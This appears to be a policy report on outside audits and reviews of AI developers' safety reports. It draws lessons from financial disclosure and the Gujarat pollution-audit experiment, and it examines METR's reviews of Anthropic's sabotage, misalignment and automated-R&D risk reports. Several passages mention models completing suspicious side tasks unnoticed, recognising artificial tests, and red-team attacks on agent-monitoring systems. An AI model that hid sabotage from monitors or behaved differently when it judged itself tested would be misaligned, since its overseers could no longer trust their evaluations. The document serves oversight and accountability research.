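In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator with that access could learn of an unfavourable test even if the developer left it out of every report.

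But Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, has commercial ties to the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. One assessment contract may matter little to a company of Accenture's size, but Accenture could also lose its other business with Anthropic if it published a damaging report.

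Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled. Until those standards are settled, outsiders can't tell whether an embedded evaluator would be free to publish what it found. According to CNBC, OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

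The White House accord extended the idea to more companies. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices, according to NPR. A company could therefore choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and the evaluator might only test a model. CNBC notes that the companies and the president have not settled who will pay the outsiders, how much access they will get or to whom they will report.

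### The first audit laws

Campaigners wanted California's and New York's laws on advanced AI to require audits, but neither kept the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois became the first state to require such audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

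The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before this requirement applies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

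The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and reports, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the auditor's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

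This audit could detect some selective disclosure. The same section of the law requires large developers to publish summaries of their frameworks' risk assessments, as California's law does. An auditor could compare the developer's internal list of those assessments with the published summaries and report any omissions. But the law doesn't clearly require auditors to make that comparison, and it wouldn't cover tests outside the framework. A developer with a narrow framework would have less to disclose, and the auditor would have less to check.

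The law also leaves the required level of assurance unclear. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues say that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for frontier AI. One auditor could spend three weeks reading policies and another six months repeating tests, and both could conclude that a developer had substantially complied. Readers would have to check the methods section of each audit report to see the difference.

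Developers choose what to redact, under much the same rules as in California. DLA Piper points out that the law gives state officials no explicit right to see the unredacted report. But the law does exempt unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

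Other governments may follow. Two members of Congress have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Illinois will let developers comply through a federal law that it has designated as equivalent, if that law requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

California has started by regulating the auditors. *AB 1405* requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls for an AI system comply with state law. The law doesn't itself require any developer to hire an auditor. Ramos, a reporter in California, writes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits.

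Registered auditors can't assess their own work, and they can't audit a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for twelve months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could still hope for an offer afterwards.

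The auditor must describe in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. If a developer withheld its test logs, for example, the auditor would have to report that. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the developer, which could keep it private unless another law required publication.

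## What happened to repeated and audited reports in other industries?

In older reporting systems, repeated reports have become longer and more generic, although they still contain warnings that most readers miss. Companies that report voluntarily have often left out bad news. Audits don't guarantee honest reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported false pollution readings on a large scale. When researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work, false reports fell by about 80 percent and pollution also fell.

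### Do annual reports become more repetitive?

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator. Like successive system cards, these reports cover much the same subjects each time and are written by a company with a reason to look good. Executives explain the company's results in a section called management's discussion and analysis. The SEC had expressed concern about how informative this section was.

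*Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) measured how much companies rewrote the management discussion and analysis (MD&A) in their annual reports each year from 1997 to 2006. Investors probably learn little from a discussion that barely changes when the company's business has changed a lot. Companies with larger economic changes did rewrite more, and share prices moved more when a company filed a heavily rewritten discussion. But companies rewrote less as the decade went on, even though the discussions grew longer, and investors reacted less to the changes.

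Brown and Tucker compared texts using cosine similarity, which runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). If no word appears twice in either text, the score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. "Testing found no serious risk" and "Testing found one serious risk" share four of their five words, so they score 4/√(5 × 5), or 0.8, although they say opposite things. "Our evaluations revealed nothing dangerous" shares no words with the first sentence and scores 0, although it means almost the same. The method can find changed passages in thousands of reports, but someone has to read those passages to tell whether the meaning changed.

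*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) used a larger sample of 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013.

| Measure | What they counted | Change in the median report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | From 23,000 to nearly 50,000 |
| Repetition within the report | Words in sentences that appear elsewhere in the report | From 800 to almost 3,300 |
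| Repetition from the previous year | Words in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the company's last report | Tripled |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences containing a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies | Tripled |
| Specificity | Named people, places and organisations, times and numbers, per 1,000 words | Fell almost every year |
| Hard information | Numbers per 1,000 words, leaving out dates and section numbers | Fell almost every year |

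These reports became less specific per page, but they probably contained more specific facts in total. After allowing for differences between companies, Dyer and colleagues estimate that specificity fell by 0.74 terms per 1,000 words each year, or about 12.5 over the whole period, compared with an average of 52 across all years. The median report more than doubled in length, so the number of specific terms in it still rose, but readers had more text to search. System cards that grow from 150 pages to 244 could have the same effect even if no facts are removed.

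Most of the growth in report length came from new rules. Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text into 150 topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the extra length: the valuation of assets, internal controls and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year a new accounting standard or SEC requirement took effect. Company size, complexity, losses and debt also affected length, but they didn't explain the trend, which was similar among companies that stayed in the sample throughout.

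Companies also wrote at length about these topics when the topics barely applied to them, and that text was especially generic. This happened less with asset valuation, where companies seem to have had more freedom to match their disclosure to each topic's importance. California's and New York's laws could have the same effect because they require every large developer to describe the same ten matters. A developer with little to report on one of them may fill the space with text that would suit any company. Legislators could reduce the problem by letting developers state briefly that a matter doesn't apply and why.

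Regulators can sometimes improve the writing in reports, at least for a while. The median report became easier to read between 1998 and 2000, probably because the SEC had told companies to use plain English. It then became harder in each of the next twelve years.

These text measures are only rough signs of informativeness. For example, a sentence that combines a stock phrase with an important figure counts as boilerplate. Dyer and colleagues don't claim that the trends made reports less useful overall, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding because their study is so high-level.

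### What does changed wording predict?

One benefit of repetition is that changes stand out to anyone who compares the reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with those from a year earlier, and found that changes in wording often came before bad news.

One example is Baxter, a medical products company that made Colleague infusion pumps. In its report for 2008, Baxter said it might face additional charges related to the pumps. In the next report, published on 23 February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Its share price barely moved. Two months later, newspapers reported that regulators were tightening the rules on pumps, and then that Baxter had to recall its own. The shares lost more than 20 percent in about two weeks.

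The pattern held across the market. Cohen and colleagues calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had changed their reports least and betting against those that had changed them most. After adjusting for standard measures of risk, the return was 0.34 to 0.58 percent a month, or up to 7 percent a year. Changes in the section on risk factors were the most informative. Trading on them earned 1.88 percent a month, although that estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 0.5 to 3.2 percent. Changes also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits.

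Brown and Tucker found that share prices now respond little when companies file reports that differ from the previous one, and Cohen and colleagues found the same. Brown and Tucker saw this as a sign that management's discussion had become less useful, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the information is there and investors overlook it. They found that when more investors had downloaded both the new report and the previous one, prices reacted more immediately and drifted less afterwards. Investors also missed less when the text included explicit comparisons, with phrases such as "compared to last year".

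The evidence for overlooked information is strong, because the later falls in price would be hard to explain if the changed passages had been uninformative. But the reports may still have become harder to use, since a warning conveyed by changing one sentence among 50,000 words informs only people who look for it. Financial tables avoid this problem by showing earlier years' figures beside the new ones, but companies rarely do the same with text. AI developers could show their previous main conclusions beside the new ones, so that readers would immediately see changes such as Anthropic's assessment of misalignment going from "very low risk" to "low risk".

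By an automated reading, 86 percent of the changes in company reports had a negative tone, and the other 14 percent predicted gains. Cohen and colleagues suggest that lawsuits partly explain the negative tone, since shareholders usually sue over bad news that a company failed to disclose. They also cite Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits updated their cautionary language more, but didn't remove the old warnings once the risk had fallen.

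### Reporting the good projects

American companies could once report their cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government registry. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared the cuts that electricity companies claimed with their actual emissions, using detailed fuel data that the companies had to give the federal energy regulator. According to *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, a University of Michigan news release about the research, emissions had increased for 323 of the 550 reports, or 59 percent.

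The registry's rules were so loose that the companies didn't need to lie. A company could report on a single project or on its whole business. Suppose it cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes at one power station while they rose by 40,000 tonnes at another. It could report the cut of 10,000 and leave out the overall rise of 30,000. A company could also choose whether to compare its emissions with any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years or a hypothetical level. An AI developer can similarly choose which earlier model to compare a new one with.

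Companies that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions more than those that joined. A reader who saw only the registry would have misjudged which companies were cleaner, and would have needed the fuel data to correct the mistake. AI developers file no comparable public data, so nobody could repeat this study on system cards.

Mandatory reporting had a better result. From 2010, the US government required facilities emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, and published the figures. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, estimate that power plants covered by the rule cut their emission rates by 7 percent, and that plants owned by listed companies cut theirs by more.

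But emissions rose by at least 25 percent at some small, exempt plants, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). If companies moved production to plants that didn't have to report, the total reduction was smaller than 7 percent. The new AI laws leave a similar gap for models that developers use only internally.

### Why assured reports can look better than they are

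Many studies of assurance compare companies that pay for an outside check with companies that don't. These comparisons are unreliable because companies choose whether to have the check, and those with good reports have more reason to want it.

Suppose there are 100 companies. Half are careful and produce reports that score 80 for quality, while the rest are careless and produce reports that score 40. Assurance doesn't change any report's score. If 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones buy it, assured reports will average 72 and the others 48. A researcher who compared the two averages would credit assurance with a gain of 24 points that it didn't cause.

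The error can also go the other way. If careless companies buy assurance to repair their reputations and careful ones see no need for it, the assured companies will do worse on average and assurance will appear to do harm. Counting corrections doesn't solve the problem, because a good assurer finds mistakes, so a company that hires one may correct its reports more often than a company whose mistakes nobody has noticed.

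Researchers can remove part of this bias statistically. Jennifer Tucker, who co-wrote the study of management's discussion, distinguishes two cases in a 2010 article listed in University of Florida's *Publications*. If companies with and without assurance differ in ways researchers can observe, such as size, they can match each assured company with a similar one that has no assurance. If the companies differ in ways researchers can't observe, such as managers' honesty, they have to model the decision to buy assurance and adjust for it. That adjustment depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

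The same problem affects any comparison of AI developers, because a developer that invites outsiders to examine its risk report may already have been more open than its rivals. The most reliable solution is to assign companies to different kinds of audit at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such a lottery with the pollution regulator in Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

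The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could take on at most 15 factories, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

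The experiment covered all 473 factories that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system, which had four parts and ran for two years, and the other 240 carried on as before.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
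- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

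Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual conditions in both groups.

The old audits were badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73 percent of factories in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19 percent were in that band and 59 percent were above the limit. Auditors seem to have invented figures that looked compliant without being suspiciously good. They also reported too few very clean factories, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a passing figure than to measure a low one.

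The next table covers all the pollutants together and compares auditors' reports with the repeat readings.

| Difference between auditors' reports and repeat readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Extra readings reported just below the limit | 27.0 percentage points | 8.5 percentage points |
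| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by 81 percent under the reform. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the reform didn't simply attract more honest firms.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the main results. Duflo and colleagues chose which factories to check under the old system partly to cover auditors who worked in both groups, so those factories weren't a purely random sample. When they compared audits only within the same firm, the improvement measured against repeat readings was 0.15 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

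Factories under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for some of it, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the overall difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

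The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them, which fits the way it punished offenders. It seldom closed factories slightly over the limit or cut off their electricity, but these penalties made up more than 70 percent of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit.

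Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they stress that both numbers are tentative. They also caution that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### What the experiment compared

The experiment compared auditors who depended on the factory with auditors who didn't. Every factory was supposed to have an audit, so the experiment can't show whether an audit is better than none. If anything, the results for the old system suggest that an ordinary audit can do harm, since the regulator received thousands of readings that it had good reason to ignore.

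The experiment also doesn't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the factories received all of it together, but there are some clues. The pollution auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, but the lottery didn't determine that timing, so something else might have changed too. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after someone checked one of their factories.

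The parts probably depended on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. If the fund had paid auditors more without any checks, they could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

The reform also did little about missing reports. In each year, about 30 percent of factories in the reformed group filed no audit, much the same as under the old system. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the factories that didn't file included especially dirty ones. Even with better auditors, someone else has to pursue companies that don't file.

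### Audits of online platforms

The closest arrangement in the technology industry is the audit of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. As adopted in 2022, the Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. At least once a year, they must also pay an independent auditor to check whether they complied with the Act.

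The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must then publish the audit report with its own risk assessment and its response to the auditor's recommendations, though it may remove confidential material. Readers can compare the company's account with the auditor's, which they can't do when an AI developer keeps an outside review private.

The Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and a platform can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. Gujarat's old system had a stricter limit of three years and still failed. Illinois has chosen much the same model for AI, with developers hiring their own auditors.

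Large audit firms may behave better than Gujarat's small ones because they have more valuable reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help in markets with few auditors, but they doubt that it is enough, given the record of auditors and credit rating agencies in the United States. The platform audits can't yet settle the question, because all the largest platforms must be audited and there is no similar unaudited group to compare them with.

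### What carries over to AI?

The Gujarat reform relied on repeatable measurements. Auditors and checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large and consistent gap between their readings pointed to a false report. But two honest teams testing an AI model can get very different scores because their elicitation differs. If auditors' pay depended on matching a second team's score, they might avoid trying harder than they expected that team to try. A checker would first have to rerun the developer's test with the same settings to verify the published score. A separate test with better elicitation could then show whether that score understated what the model can do.

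Random checks are the easiest part of the reform to copy. After each system card is published, an outside body could pick a fifth of its results and rerun those tests on the released model. Developers wouldn't know which results it would pick, so they would have to be careful with all of them. These checks would catch false scores but would miss tests that the developer left out, unless the body picked from the developer's internal list. This was less of a problem in Gujarat, because the regulations specified which pollutants every auditor had to measure.

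Assigning auditors at random would be harder to study in AI because there are so few developers. Suppose researchers split twelve developers evenly into an ordinary group and a reformed group, then found false claims from four developers in the ordinary group and none in the reformed group. A difference that large would still arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, which is more often than most researchers accept. They could randomise individual claims instead of developers, but a developer that expected checks on some claims might become more careful about the rest, as auditors in Gujarat seem to have done.

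The methods for studying annual reports apply more directly to AI. Anyone can measure how much of a system card repeats the previous one or uses phrases common to the whole industry. But financial researchers had tens of thousands of reports with the same headings and could test whether changes in wording predicted later profits. AI developers have published far fewer cards and retire tests as models improve, and there is no agreed measure, comparable to profit, of how dangerous a model turned out to be. Incidents might serve as a substitute, though serious ones are rare and companies may not report them publicly.

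Legal pressure to disclose is also weaker for AI developers. Investors can sue a listed company that hides bad news, and their losses can be very large, so managers have a strong reason to disclose it. The fines in the new state AI laws are small by comparison. An AI developer that sells shares to the public also has duties to its investors, but those duties cover what matters to the share price, and a model can endanger outsiders without harming the business.

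Gujarat also had an established auditing profession. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's two regions, and more firms wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories could check the results. In AI, a few nonprofits, companies and government institutes can test the most advanced models, and several of them already work for the developers. A central fund could pay them without involving the developer, but if it assigned them by lottery, the same few organisations would have to both conduct the audits and check them.

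## Has outside review made AI safety reports more informative?

Outside reviewers have corrected errors in AI developers' risk reports, exposed weak reasoning and, in one case, disputed whether a company's models were still below its own warning threshold. But the public has seen only part of what the reviewers learned, and nobody knows how much outside review improves reports in general. The best-documented cases all involve one developer, Anthropic, and one reviewer, METR.

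Anthropic began with a trial report, released in October 2025, on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the work as practice for obligations the company might take on later, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Anthropic had shared its drafts with METR, both with and without redactions, and METR agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

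### What changed between two drafts

METR published the dates and the differences between drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can follow the process step by step. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a draft that included five passages it planned to remove from the public version. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent its comments on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

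The revision led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections, leaving six significant and nine minor ones. METR called an issue significant if it made a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion.

One of METR's dropped objections was that Anthropic had argued mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could also produce dangerous goals. METR had also wanted Anthropic to say more clearly what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, preferably in a form that a test could prove wrong. Such a change makes a report more informative because outsiders can then check the claim. When METR (2026) published its review, it expected the public report to match the revised draft in content.

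METR also rated 15 of the report's claims. It found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of them, but it agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the other claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because it expected the model to recognise that some of the tests were artificial.

METR found no significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. This finding concerns whether the report clearly explained the evidence it used, and is much weaker than a finding that the report was complete. Anthropic privately told METR various things that it left out of the report, and METR did not assess whether each of them should have been included.

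Some of those private facts reached the public through METR. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere in the report. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4 percent of them, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

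Other facts stayed private. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the predecessors of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research especially often. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused less often, and METR objected that Anthropic had not explained the improvement. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the improvement in correspondence. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but they still don't know what caused the improvement.

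METR's assessment of the five redactions was more useful to the public. METR thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without helping readers much, although part of one could have been published with little harm. It also corrected the reasons Anthropic gave for two of the redactions. One passage withheld as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and another withheld for public safety also concerned the company's own security. Public readers couldn't have discovered any of this, and METR's assessment is close to the kind of statement from a trusted reader that STREAM recommends.

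### A survey of 16 employees

METR found a clear error in Anthropic's next report. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the older tests for those tests to rule anything out. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software.

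METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR the questions, and the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have chosen it. Sixteen such answers would therefore be compatible with a risk close to 50 percent, so they don't show that the risk is very low.

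The answers were also less uniform than Anthropic's summary suggested. Five employees had first answered that the model was likely to reach the threshold or already could. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers but did not follow up with the people who had given reassuring ones. Four of the five then said the threshold had not been met, while the fifth never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them after a follow-up, and that one had not answered. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

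Readers of the Opus 4.6 system card could already see that five people had changed their minds, but they couldn't see the missing answer, the range of options or the survey's wording. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results in deciding whether to rule out a higher safety level, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent", surveying more people and using neutral wording.

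METR wrote two versions of this review. In the original, it treated the miscounted answer as a significant flaw in how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the passage, so it dropped the flaw from its assessment and described it only in a footnote and an appendix. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original, where the miscounted answer appears in the opening summary.

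METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Those months of use came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6. METR published the review on 8 May, three months after the release, when it could still correct the record. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

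### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

METR's reviews in autumn 2026 concerned Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized it in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

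METR went much further in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI development. METR's researchers analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate included unreleased Anthropic models. This mattered because, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards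 Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

METR then used this evidence to judge the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whose colleagues did the review, went further, writing in a comment that thezvi quotes that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

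These findings don't flatly contradict Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5, in which the company reported seeing no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. Suppose the pace had risen to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused just over half of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.5 times its old level. If AI caused the whole increase, the figure would be 1.9, and the top of METR's range is well above 2. Whether Anthropic's statement holds therefore depends on how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI and which earlier period it treats as normal. Someone who read only the system card would not have known how close the result was to a doubling.

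Anthropic has promised to publish its own, fuller analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish made the promise in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), in which he also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic might have planned the analysis anyway, but it will now have to explain any difference from METR's figures.

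### More access, more redaction

METR saw far more in November than in the earlier reviews, and it could publish a smaller share of what mattered.

| Review in 2026 | What METR used | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Veto or redact | METR reworded one minor point |
| May, automated research | Report, supplementary document, survey questions | Veto or redact | No redactions |
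| October, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| November, pace of AI research | About 11 weeks of internal data, interviews, private version of the report | Redact anything that wasn't public | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since any competitor could use a detailed account of what makes AI research faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off, but thought the company was right to make them. thezvi particularly regretted the removal of the analysis of bottlenecks, which might show whether the acceleration will continue.

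METR had secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. It did so and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. They can revise their view of Anthropic if they trust METR, but they can check only a small part of the reasoning. In March this hardly mattered, because the redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

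Anthropic's power to veto a review also creates a risk that readers will see only favourable ones. METR reduced this risk in March and May by keeping the right to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. Readers could then have noticed if a review was blocked, and in Dye's model of disclosure they have good reason to be suspicious of silence once they know that a result exists. METR has said that it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

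Outside review has already made AI safety reports somewhat more informative. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its industry-level text. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but added that it had not designed the project to provide robust accountability.

Access may widen further. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers much the same access to its internal systems as its staff have. Companies have some reason to worry about the security of such arrangements. METR reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

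### How system cards present outside testing

Most readers meet outside testing as a sentence or two in a system card, and the usefulness of those sentences varies widely.

| What the developer provides | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A result from unnamed testers | Google on Gemini 3 Pro | Nothing beyond trusting Google, since there is nobody to ask |
| A statement that outside testing supported its conclusion | Anthropic's summary on AI research for Opus 5.5 | Look for the method elsewhere |
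| The tester's name and the versions it received | OpenAI on SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Judge whether refusals or filters could have lowered the scores |
| A model that the tester also reports on separately | METR's summaries on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 | Compare the tester's words with the developer's |

A separate account by the tester is the best protection against selective quotation. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. A company's card could mislead readers by accurately reporting only one of these findings, and they would need METR's own text to discover the other.

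When a card contains no outside results, readers can't tell whether the developer allowed no outside tests or holds results that a contract keeps private. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to private information can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

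A developer could remove much of this doubt by using a few lines of its report to list every outside organization that tested the model, including those whose results it left out. For each one, the list would state which version and safeguards the organization tested, how long it had to test them, and whether it was free to publish its findings.

Outsiders can also test the safeguards a card describes. METR lists two such exercises, each lasting three weeks. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. The testers found at least several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. When a company reports that it monitors its agents, such a test gives readers some idea of how well the monitoring works.

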